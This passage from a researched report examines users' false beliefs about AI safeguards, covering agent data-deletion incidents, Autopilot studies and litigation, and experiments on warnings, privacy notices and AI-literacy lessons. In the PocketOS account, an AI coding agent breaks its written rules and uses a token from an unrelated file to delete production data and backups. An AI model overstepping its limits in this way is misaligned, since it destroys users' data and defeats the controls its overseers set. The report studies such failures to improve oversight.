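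The difference matters more as an agent takes more actions. Suppose that, despite an instruction, there is a probability *p* of a forbidden deletion at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such deletion in *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that the agent deletes the data at any one step, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a deletion over 10,000 steps is about 63%. An enforced permission stops the deletion every time, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the data.

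That condition was not met at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the April 2026 incident in a post about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In a file unrelated to its task, it found a token, which works like a password for software, and used it to send a single command that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

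PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such text is "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its answer listed the rules it had broken and included a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The answer is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it after the deletion, but it does support Crane's claim that the rules were among the agent's instructions.

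Crane also had a false belief. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and left it within the agent's reach, and Crane did not know that it could also delete production data. He wrote that every Railway token had full access. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

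Railway's undo feature also depended on how someone deleted the data. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request through the API, the channel for software, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, but before then a careful customer could have deleted a test volume by hand, restored it and concluded that agents' mistakes were reversible too. A feature inventory should therefore list undo separately for each way a person or an agent can delete something.

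The table gives three common beliefs about agents, with an instruction and an enforced safeguard for each.

| Belief | Instruction | Enforced safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can't touch the live data." | "Work only on the test copy." | The agent's login opens only the test database. | The agent finds another login that opens the live one. |
| "It has to ask me first." | "Ask before you delete anything." | The service waits for a person to confirm outside the agent's control. | The person misunderstands what the agent is about to delete. |
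| "I can undo it." | "Make a backup before you start." | The service delays every deletion by 48 hours. | Nobody notices the deletion in time. |

To find out which safeguard a user is relying on, a researcher can ask, "What would stop the agent from deleting this?" A user who answers "I told it not to" is describing an instruction. A tester can then create a worthless database with the same protections and try to delete it using the agent's login. If the service blocks the deletion, the restriction works for that login and that method. If the tester only asks the agent to delete the database and it declines, that is much weaker evidence, because the agent may act differently next time.

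### Assumed and tested backups

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs an online platform for data courses, lost his database even though the AI agent Claude Code had told him which command it was about to run. In February 2026 he was using it to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev describes the full sequence of events in his blog post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata).

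Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, and Grigorev had left that record on his old computer. On the new one, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating duplicates. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old record across. The agent loaded this record, which described the real course platform, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

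He had seen the announcement and could have stopped the agent, but he was wrong about what the command would destroy. An enforced confirmation button would probably not have helped, because he would have pressed it. He had also ignored the agent's useful earlier warning to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the platform's, and had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

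Grigorev also believed he had backups. His hosting provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made them automatically every night, but the same command deleted those too. He found a log entry for the latest backup but could not open it. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy he could not see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. In his review, he admits that he relied too much on backups he "assumed existed" and that he had never fully tested restoring one.

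People who assume they have a backup are relying on a setting, a log entry or a line in the documentation. To test that belief, someone has to restore the data to a separate place and use it. Grigorev now does this daily with a program that builds a new database from the night's backup and runs a simple query to confirm that the data is readable. He also keeps copies that Terraform does not control, so that one command can't remove both the original and every backup. PocketOS had a similar weakness. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", that he had evidently not taken into account.

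Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all got their data back, but none of them knew beforehand that they would. For PocketOS and Grigorev, recovery depended on a hosting company's staff and on copies that the customer could not see. Incidents that become news are a poor sample, so they cannot show how often agents delete data or how often a backup turns out to be useless.

The speed of recovery also matters. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's files. By then, customers had arrived on a Saturday morning to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records and e-mails. A researcher testing a belief in undo should therefore ask the user to restore something, and time how long it takes.

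## Estimating what a false belief costs in missed errors

A team that has found several false beliefs about its product needs to know which to correct first. One way to compare them is to estimate how many errors each belief lets through:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × chance that a check catches the error)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI assistant drafts 1,000 replies to customers, 5% of them contain an error, and a user who checks a faulty draft finds the error 80% of the time. If she checks 60% of the drafts, she catches 24 of the 50 errors and misses 26. If she checks only 20%, she misses 42. A false belief that led her to check 20% of the drafts instead of 60% would therefore lead to 16 more missed errors per 1,000 drafts. If three in ten users held the belief, the average increase across all users would be about 5 per 1,000 drafts.

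The formula assumes that the drafts she checks are no more likely to be faulty than the rest. Someone who can spot dubious drafts would do better, although participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues were no more likely to open other web pages when the chatbot was wrong. A false belief can also make users check less carefully. If the user still opens 60% of the drafts but skims them and catches only 40% of the errors in them, she misses 38 errors. A team that recorded only how often people opened a draft would not detect this drop in care.

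A team can measure the error rate by testing a sample of outputs, but the share of outputs that people check is harder to measure. In a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, many said they checked AI output, for example against other online resources (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). But people may overstate how much they check, as the sessions with Copilot users suggested.

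The catch rate may also be lower than 80%. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check articles based on data, participants correctly labelled misleading claims in only 15 of 29 verdicts (52%).

### When checking is worth the effort

Checking an output pays when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

error probability × loss × catch rate > cost of checking

Suppose a missed error costs the user $200, a check takes $5 of her time, and a check catches 80% of errors. At a 5% error rate, a check is worth 0.05 × 200 × 0.8 = $8, so she checks. Then she comes to believe that an automatic verifier removes 70% of the errors before she sees the drafts. She now estimates the error rate at 1.5% and the value of a check at $2.40, so she stops checking.

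If the stakes vary, the belief will lead her to stop checking only some drafts. Without a verifier, she should check any draft in which an error would cost more than $125. If she believes there is one, that limit rises to about $417. She will check an important contract and skip a thank-you note whatever she believes. The belief changes what she does only for drafts between the two limits, so a team looking for its effects should study moderately important work.

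Counting only the 16 extra missed errors also overstates what the belief costs her, because she saves time by skipping 400 checks. The errors cost $3,200 at $200 each, but the skipped checks save her $2,000, so her net loss is $1,200.

Checking less would make sense if the verifier existed. The verifier would leave only 15 faulty drafts, and she would miss about 13 of them, half as many as she missed when she checked 60% of the drafts without a verifier.

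| Situation (invented numbers) | Faulty drafts that reach the user | Share checked | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier, and she knows it | 50 | 60% | 26 |
| No verifier, but she believes in one | 50 | 20% | 42 |
| A verifier removes 70% of errors | 15 | 20% | About 13 |
| A verifier removes 41%, but she expects 70% | About 29 | 20% | About 25 |

The last row uses a figure from a real checker. The automatic tool in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* gave misleading claims the right label in 12 of 29 verdicts (41%) and classed most of the others as verified. A verifier that removed 41% of the errors would barely make up for the checks the user dropped, and if it removed less than about 38%, she would miss more errors than she did without it. Twenty-nine verdicts are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation shows how overestimating a real safeguard can cancel its benefit.

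There is some evidence that people make this trade-off. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, participants adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

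*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had briefly used an AI tool for literature reviews how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking. Twenty-two rated their trust 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who expected to save more time tended to report more trust, but the correlation was modest (0.30), and general enthusiasm for AI could explain both the trust and the expected time savings.

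However, some users check less without deciding to. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Correcting a false belief may do little for someone who skips checks out of habit.

### What drivers infer from a name

Cars offer a longer record of how people behave when they overestimate automation. Many have partial automation, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Watching the road is the driver's equivalent of checking an AI product's output.

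The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, tested whether the names of these systems affect what people think is safe. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that interviewers asked more than 2,000 drivers about two of five names each, chosen at random, without mentioning the car brands or describing the systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, while 33% or less thought so for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be fine to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

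The interviewers assigned the names at random, so differences between the groups of drivers are unlikely to explain a gap this large. But respondents may have recognised "Autopilot" from news about Tesla, so the survey may have measured the name's reputation as well as the name itself. The gap also varied by behaviour. In a table in IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022), 37% thought it safe to keep their feet away from the pedals with Autopilot, the same share as for Cadillac's Super Cruise.

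Thinking that it is safe to let go of the wheel is different from thinking that the car drives itself. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that the car could drive itself. The two surveys covered different populations, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a company that asked only whether the car drives itself could easily conclude that its customers understood the product.

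The 2019 survey measured beliefs and did not observe anyone driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) comes closer to measuring behaviour. It describes a survey of about 600 owners who regularly used partial automation and said they were more likely to eat, text or do other things while using it than while driving unassisted. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist felt comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road.

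The names alone cannot explain these results. In the 2019 survey, people were less likely to think it safe to let go of the wheel with "Super Cruise" than with "Autopilot", but Super Cruise owners were the most comfortable not watching the road. Super Cruise is designed to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. Some owners may have inferred that they did not need to watch the road either. The groups also differed in age and sex, and comfort does not prove a false belief, since a driver may know the risk and accept it.

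### Evidence from crashes

IIHS lists three fatal Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, later examined a larger group of crashes and found that drivers were not engaged enough in driving. It also found that crashes in which drivers reacted late or not at all occurred across all versions of Tesla's hardware, and concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate what the system could do.

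Such investigations show that inattention can be fatal, but they cannot establish how much of that inattention comes from false beliefs. Investigators see the trips that ended in a crash, but not those on which an inattentive driver was lucky or an attentive one took over in time. They often cannot ask the driver what he expected the car to do.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is unusually informative because the driver survived and testified. In April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

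McGee knew a lot about the system's limits. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records his testimony that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely, and that the car would not stop at signs or traffic lights. But he also thought that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". He said at the trial that he had become "too comfortable" as his successful drives added up, and had expected the car to help if he made a mistake, according to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

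McGee's belief was partly true. The car had automatic emergency braking that could work at up to 90 mph. It detected the Chevrolet and a pedestrian but did not brake or warn him. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit, and the two sides disagreed about whether this also turned off emergency braking. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had shown an alert that the cruise control would not brake. He may therefore have been relying on a real safeguard in conditions where it did not work.

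It is less clear that this belief made him look away. Mary Cummings, an expert for the victims' side, thought McGee had expected the car to "pick up his slack". She conceded that he might have been distracted without Autopilot too, and that saying otherwise with confidence would be speculative. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, in which the car turned Autopilot off because he was not paying attention. He often restarted it by pulling over, shifting into park, and then shifting back into drive. These events suggest that he was habitually inattentive while using Autopilot, but they can't show how attentively he drove without it.

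### The verdict and Tesla's names

Judge Beth Bloom reasoned that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible for the crash, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid it (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, which Bloom refused to overturn in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The award includes $200 million in punitive damages, which Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against, noting that the jury found McGee primarily responsible for the crash.

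Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the appeal, listed the case as pending in summer 2026. The verdict concerns legal responsibility, so it does not measure how much a false belief reduces a driver's attention.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles dealt with the names separately, adopting an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. Electrek (2026) quotes the ruling as placing the name in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

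Comparing drivers before and after the change would not isolate the effect of the name. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reports that Tesla also dropped Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, from new cars. If drivers of those cars pay more attention, it may be because they have to steer.

### What carries over to chatbots and agents

McGee's testimony shows that general questions can miss false beliefs among users of any AI product. He would have correctly answered "Does Autopilot make your car self-driving?", and only a question about a parked car would have revealed his mistaken belief.

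The person who skips a check may also not be the one who suffers the loss. McGee endangered two strangers, and Steven Schwartz put his client's case at risk. Someone who considers only her own losses will check less than she should, even after her false beliefs about the product are corrected.

The size of the effect in cars does not carry over to chatbots, because checking works differently. McGee had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He only had to look up and brake. A chatbot user can often take an hour, but a made-up court decision may look exactly like a real one, so she has to consult another source.

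Cars can also detect some inattention through sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver, but a chatbot usually cannot detect whether someone checked its answer against a book or another website. And unlike a crash, a wrong figure in a report may never be noticed. Chatbot users may therefore have fewer chances to learn that they are checking too little.

An AI agent carrying out a task is more like a car than a chatbot, because it can do damage before anyone reacts, as the one at PocketOS did. If the agent stops and shows its work for approval, the user's task is closer to checking a chatbot's answer.

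Users may then rely on substitutes for a full check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Tests are a safeguard, but they catch only the faults they were written to catch.

Users' confidence does not reliably show whether such checks succeed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new interface for finding errors in a computer-use agent's work. Participants felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A team that used confidence to estimate the catch rate in the formula would have overestimated it.

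### Experiments with imaginary AI help

Researchers can isolate the effect of a belief by giving everyone the same product and varying only what they say about it. In placebo studies, they tell people that an AI is helping them when it is not.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave 369 people word puzzles. They told a third of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty using their webcam image, and another third that it would respond to their mistakes. The rest expected no help. No AI adjusted the puzzles for any group. Both descriptions raised people's expectations of their performance, but error rates did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they believed the AI was helping,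 but again the error rate did not change significantly.

These null results do not show that imagined safeguards are harmless. The participants had no AI output to check, and believing that software had chosen a suitable puzzle gave them no reason to be less careful. The errors counted were also their own, so the error rate does not measure how many AI mistakes they would catch.

A later experiment with a computer mouse is slightly more relevant because the imaginary AI was supposed to correct users' mistakes. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In one condition, they told the students that machine learning would correct jerky or inaccurate movements, and staged a setup error to make the story convincing. In another, they said the mouse responded to signals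 from a sensor under the student's other hand. Students expected to do better in both conditions, but their error rate, combined speed and accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability did not differ from those in the condition without a claimed enhancement.

The students did not miss more targets, as they might have if they had relied on the imaginary correction and aimed less carefully. This is weak evidence that believing in error correction need not make people careless. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one. Clicking also takes so little effort that carelessness would have saved the students little, whereas checking a long answer can take several minutes.

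Another placebo study, *AI enhances our performance* (2023), found that participants performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI was helping them, even though the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to work poorly. Differences in the tasks may explain why this study found an effect when others did not. Its result is a reason not to assume that believing in help always makes people less careful.

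How much people rely on advice bears more directly on oversight. von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which labelling an ordinary statistical model as "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. Here again, a change in belief did not change behaviour. However, participants were told what kind of system they were using, not that anything had verified its output.

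Experiments that measure how well people detect AI errors often change more than what people believe about the AI. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers with the help of retrieved passages or AI-written explanations. Both kinds of support made judging more efficient without reducing overall accuracy, but in one condition, people relied more on AI-written support and detected fewer errors. The support may have led them to think the answer had already been checked, or it may have contained a persuasive mistake.

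To test the mechanism directly, researchers could give all participants the same answers, some of them wrong, and tell a random half that a second system had verified each one. They would then ask what participants believed, record how many answers they checked, and count the errors they caught. If participants believed the claim but checked just as many answers, the false belief would add no missed errors in the formula. If they checked as many but caught fewer errors, their checks were less thorough. A third group with a working verifier would show whether people who check less still miss fewer errors when the safeguard is real.

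## Correcting beliefs with notices, teaching and interface signals

When users hold a harmful false belief that a product has a certain feature, the team can remove whatever suggests the feature, build the feature, show users that it is missing when they are about to rely on it, or teach them how the product works. The right choice depends mainly on where the belief came from.

### Choosing a correction

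| Correction | Cause of the belief | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | The product or its marketing suggests a feature that does not exist. | A "thinking" message mentions psychological studies that the chatbot never consulted. | The cue may also help users, or sales. |
| Build the feature | Users reasonably expect something useful that the product lacks. | Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the API. | Engineering work, and users may overestimate the new safeguard. |
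| Signal the absence | A real feature stops working under some conditions. | A user types a correction in a temporary chat, which will not save it. | Space on the screen and the user's attention. |
| Teach | Users bring the belief from another product. | A lawyer treats a chatbot as a legal search engine. | The user's time, and the lesson goes out of date. |

Removing a cue does little harm when the cue serves no other purpose. Deleting the line about psychological studies would not make the chatbot's advice any worse. Removing citations is harder to justify, because some users take a link as a sign of accuracy, but without links they would lose the easiest way to check. Companies may also be reluctant to give up a cue that helps sell the product. Tesla stopped marketing its cars with the name "Autopilot" in California only after a regulator had ruled against it.

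Building the feature that users believe exists, as Railway did, makes the belief true, so nobody has to read or learn anything. But some features are impossible to build, such as a way to make a recipient forget an e-mail. A safeguard that works less well than users expect can also leave as many errors missed as before it was added.

A signal has to appear where the user is making the decision, because correct information on another page is little help to someone reading a chatbot's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false AI answers, discusses a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

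Many false beliefs have more than one cause. Steven Schwartz already assumed that ChatGPT was a search engine, and the cases it invented then reinforced that assumption. Teaching would have addressed only the assumption, because preventing the false replies would have required changing ChatGPT itself.

### What browser notices corrected

The closest test of correcting belief in an imagined safeguard comes from web browsers. In private browsing mode, which Chrome calls Incognito, a browser does not keep the user's history or cookies after the session. Many people wrongly believe that the mode also hides them from the websites they visit, their internet provider or an employer whose network they are using. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once recommended incognito mode to anyone who did not want federal and state authorities to track them.

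Browsers explain private browsing on a full page when the user opens a private window. *Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested these notices on 460 people in the United States. Participants imagined a new browser called Onyx, so that their opinions about real browsers would matter less, and each saw one of 13 notices. Twelve used the actual text from Brave, Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Opera and Safari, including several mobile versions and an older Chrome text. The thirteenth was a control with a vague claim that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe".

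Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations. In one, they predicted whether two items put in an online shopping cart in private mode would still be there after the user closed the browser and reopened it in standard mode. For most situations, the researchers also asked about standard mode, to separate mistakes about private browsing from general confusion about browsers. They scored the 14 situations in which the right answer did not depend on the browser or the context.

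People who saw the vague control text got 10.4 of the 14 right on average. Those who saw the current and older Chrome desktop notices got 11.1 and 11.3. Only these two notices did significantly better than the control (p = 0.032 and 0.028), and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for comparing twelve notices with the control.

The notices affected some beliefs much more than they affected the total score. The table shows how many people wrongly thought that private mode would stop an employer from tracking their browsing on the employer's network. About 35 people saw each notice.

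| Notice | Text about employers | Wrongly expected protection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague control | None | 40.5% |
| Brave, desktop | Users are not invisible to their employer. | 13.5% |
| Brave, mobile | None | 50.0% |
| Firefox, desktop | An employer can still know which pages users visit. | 17.1% |
| Firefox, mobile | None, but it advertises "tracking protection" | 45.7% |

The belief was much rarer where the notice explicitly denied it. The results for internet providers were similar. Only 5.4% of people who saw Brave's desktop notice thought that private mode would stop their provider from tracking them, compared with 33.3% of those who saw the mobile notice. The desktop and mobile texts differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of one sentence.

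Several other misconceptions persisted. Across all 13 notices, 56.3% of participants thought that searches made in private mode while logged in to Google would not be saved to the account, 40.2% thought websites could not estimate the user's location, and 27.1% expected better protection from viruses. None of the notices mentioned Google accounts, location or viruses, so people may have learned what a notice denied and inferred the rest from the word "private". One participant reasoned that collecting a user's internet address "would defeat the purpose of privacy". Wu and colleagues suggest considering a new name for the mode, which would remove the cue.

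The study's conditions favoured the notices, because the researchers told participants to read the text and let them reopen it while answering, whereas someone opening a private window usually wants to get on with something else. A later study, *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, also found that most of its participants had incorrect mental models of the mode, and that its interface broke well-established design guidelines.

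Users' own tests can also mislead them. One of Wu's participants searched for something in private mode, then checked whether Google would suggest the same search again. It did not, so she concluded that Google had not recorded it, though it probably had. Someone who deletes a chat and sees it vanish from the list could similarly conclude that the assistant no longer has any information from it.

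These results suggest that a notice in an AI product should name the safeguard that users wrongly believe they have. For a chatbot that people use for mental health support, the notice "US health privacy law does not protect this chat", if true, would probably correct more false beliefs than "Please share information carefully". The browser study did not measure people's later behavior, so it does not show whether correcting their beliefs would lead them to disclose less.

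### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

The most common notice on AI products is a general warning about errors. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one in a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, written to fit two diagnoses about equally well, and chose a diagnosis for each. The student then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. One group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

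The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. Students in both groups seldom followed the advice, so there was little switching for the warning to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, switching was not necessarily a mistake, so the trial did not test whether the warning helps people catch a wrong answer. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the warning may have prompted some thought.

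A more specific warning can change users' opinions of an AI without greatly reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people each discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI over eight turns. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout, disclosing either that they were talking to an AI, that the AI was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and what effects this could have. The plain AI label did not significantly change how people saw the system. The two labels that disclosed sycophancy made it seem less objective and lowered other positive impressions, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people.

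Even the changes in opinion were modest. The strongest label lowered the perceived quality of the replies by 0.14 standard deviations, just under the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Still, a company that surveyed only users' opinions might have concluded that the labels worked.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found some benefit from a disclaimer. Their study used two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. The 400 participants answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and could earn a bonus both times. One group saw the advice with a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify it.

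On the logic questions only, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, meaning that people became better at telling when to follow the advice and when to keep their own answer. The other two interventions, described below, tended to make people reject good advice along with bad.

The study's design may have made the disclaimer more effective, because everyone had already worked on the question and had their own answer to fall back on before they saw the advice. Bo and colleagues did this because paid participants who see the advice immediately may have little reason to engage, which can produce artificially high overreliance. But many people ask a chatbot before thinking about a question themselves, and a disclaimer may help them less.

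Making a warning more prominent does not necessarily help. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, in bold at the end, or nowhere. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. The sample is small, and one result casts doubt on these ratings. When there was no disclaimer, people still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with averages of 3.23 to 3.40 for real disclaimers, so they are evidently poor at reporting whether a warning affected them.

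Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. Such warnings also do little to correct false beliefs about safeguards, since a user can accept that AI makes mistakes and still count on a nonexistent fact-checker to catch them. The notice "check important info" also doesn't explain how to check. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI responses, but on average they were only moderately satisfied with their ability to evaluate those responses.

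More specific information looks promising. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people find errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task. Users can learn what to check from a description such as "often misreads dates in scanned letters", but not from a general warning about mistakes.

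### Teaching people how AI works

A short lesson could correct several beliefs at once if it gave people a better mental model of AI. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested three videos, each under five minutes, on American adults with little technical knowledge of AI. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, with the example of a sentence about a favourite summer activity that might end in "beach". Another presented them as tools, with suggested uses and tips. The third presented them as companions and compared talking to them with talking to a close friend who cares.

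In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or none. They then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Only the companion video significantly changed these ratings.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
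| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so people seem to have drawn further conclusions from the general picture. A company that markets its assistant as a friend may therefore encourage beliefs that it never states.

Viewers of the machine video attributed about as many mental capacities to language models as people who had watched nothing. This does not prove that the lesson failed, because emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale and a lower cognitive rating would not always be more accurate. For example, an assistant with saved memories does remember things in a practical sense. The survey asked about language models in general, so it could not test beliefs about a particular deployment.

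Watching any of the three videos also made people more confident in their ratings than those who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7), although the companion and machine videos gave them very different ideas. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. A lesson that increases confidence without correcting the belief that matters could make users check less, though this experiment did not measure checking.

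Nine months later, Chen and colleagues measured reliance as well as beliefs. They showed the same videos to 604 new participants, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional AI that Kim and colleagues had used. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the choice of video had no significant effect on overall reliance. On average, participants in each of the four groups agreed with Theta between 74.4% and 76.6% of the time.

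The one exception was that when Theta contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video agreed with it 57.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for participants as a whole. This suggests that the lesson made people a little more alert to visible problems. It is not clear that they judged the answers better, because half of the contradictory replies reached the right conclusion. The researchers did not test how long any of the effects last.

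The machine video would not have corrected many of the beliefs that matter for oversight, because its script explains next-word prediction but not web search, saved memories or human review. A viewer who understood it perfectly might still not know whether her assistant had opened a web page.

People can also learn to use a system better without understanding it better. In *Follow the Successful Herd* (Brachman, Pan and colleagues, 2023), 252 people wrote sentences that a system turned into small automated programs, such as one that creates a file in Dropbox whenever a new message appears in Slack. When the system produced the wrong program, participants could rewrite the sentence. One group got no explanation, while each of the others got one of six kinds, some showing how the system had interpreted their words and some suggesting changes that had worked for earlier users.

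People fixed their sentences more often when they were shown words and phrases to add than when they were shown the words the system had matched, alternative matches, or words to remove. All the significant differences were between kinds of explanation, so they do not establish that any kind was better than no explanation.

Participants then rated their agreement with six statements about the system, three of them false. The groups' answers did not differ significantly. On average, participants leaned towards agreeing even with the false statements, including one that word order always determines the order of the steps (3.7 out of 5). When they described the system themselves, 59% mentioned keyword matching, which they could have known from search engines. Fewer understood how the system used sentence structure, which was less familiar.

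Brachman and colleagues suggest that designers explain how a system differs from similar ones that people already know. Schwartz might have learned more from "unlike a legal database, ChatGPT can write a case that never existed" than from a lesson on probabilities. Their results also suggest teaching a routine when a full explanation is impractical. A lawyer who always opens a case in a legal database before citing it won't cite an invented one, whatever she believes about ChatGPT. But the routine covers only that task, and she may not think to check a quotation or a filing deadline.

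### Signals where the user acts

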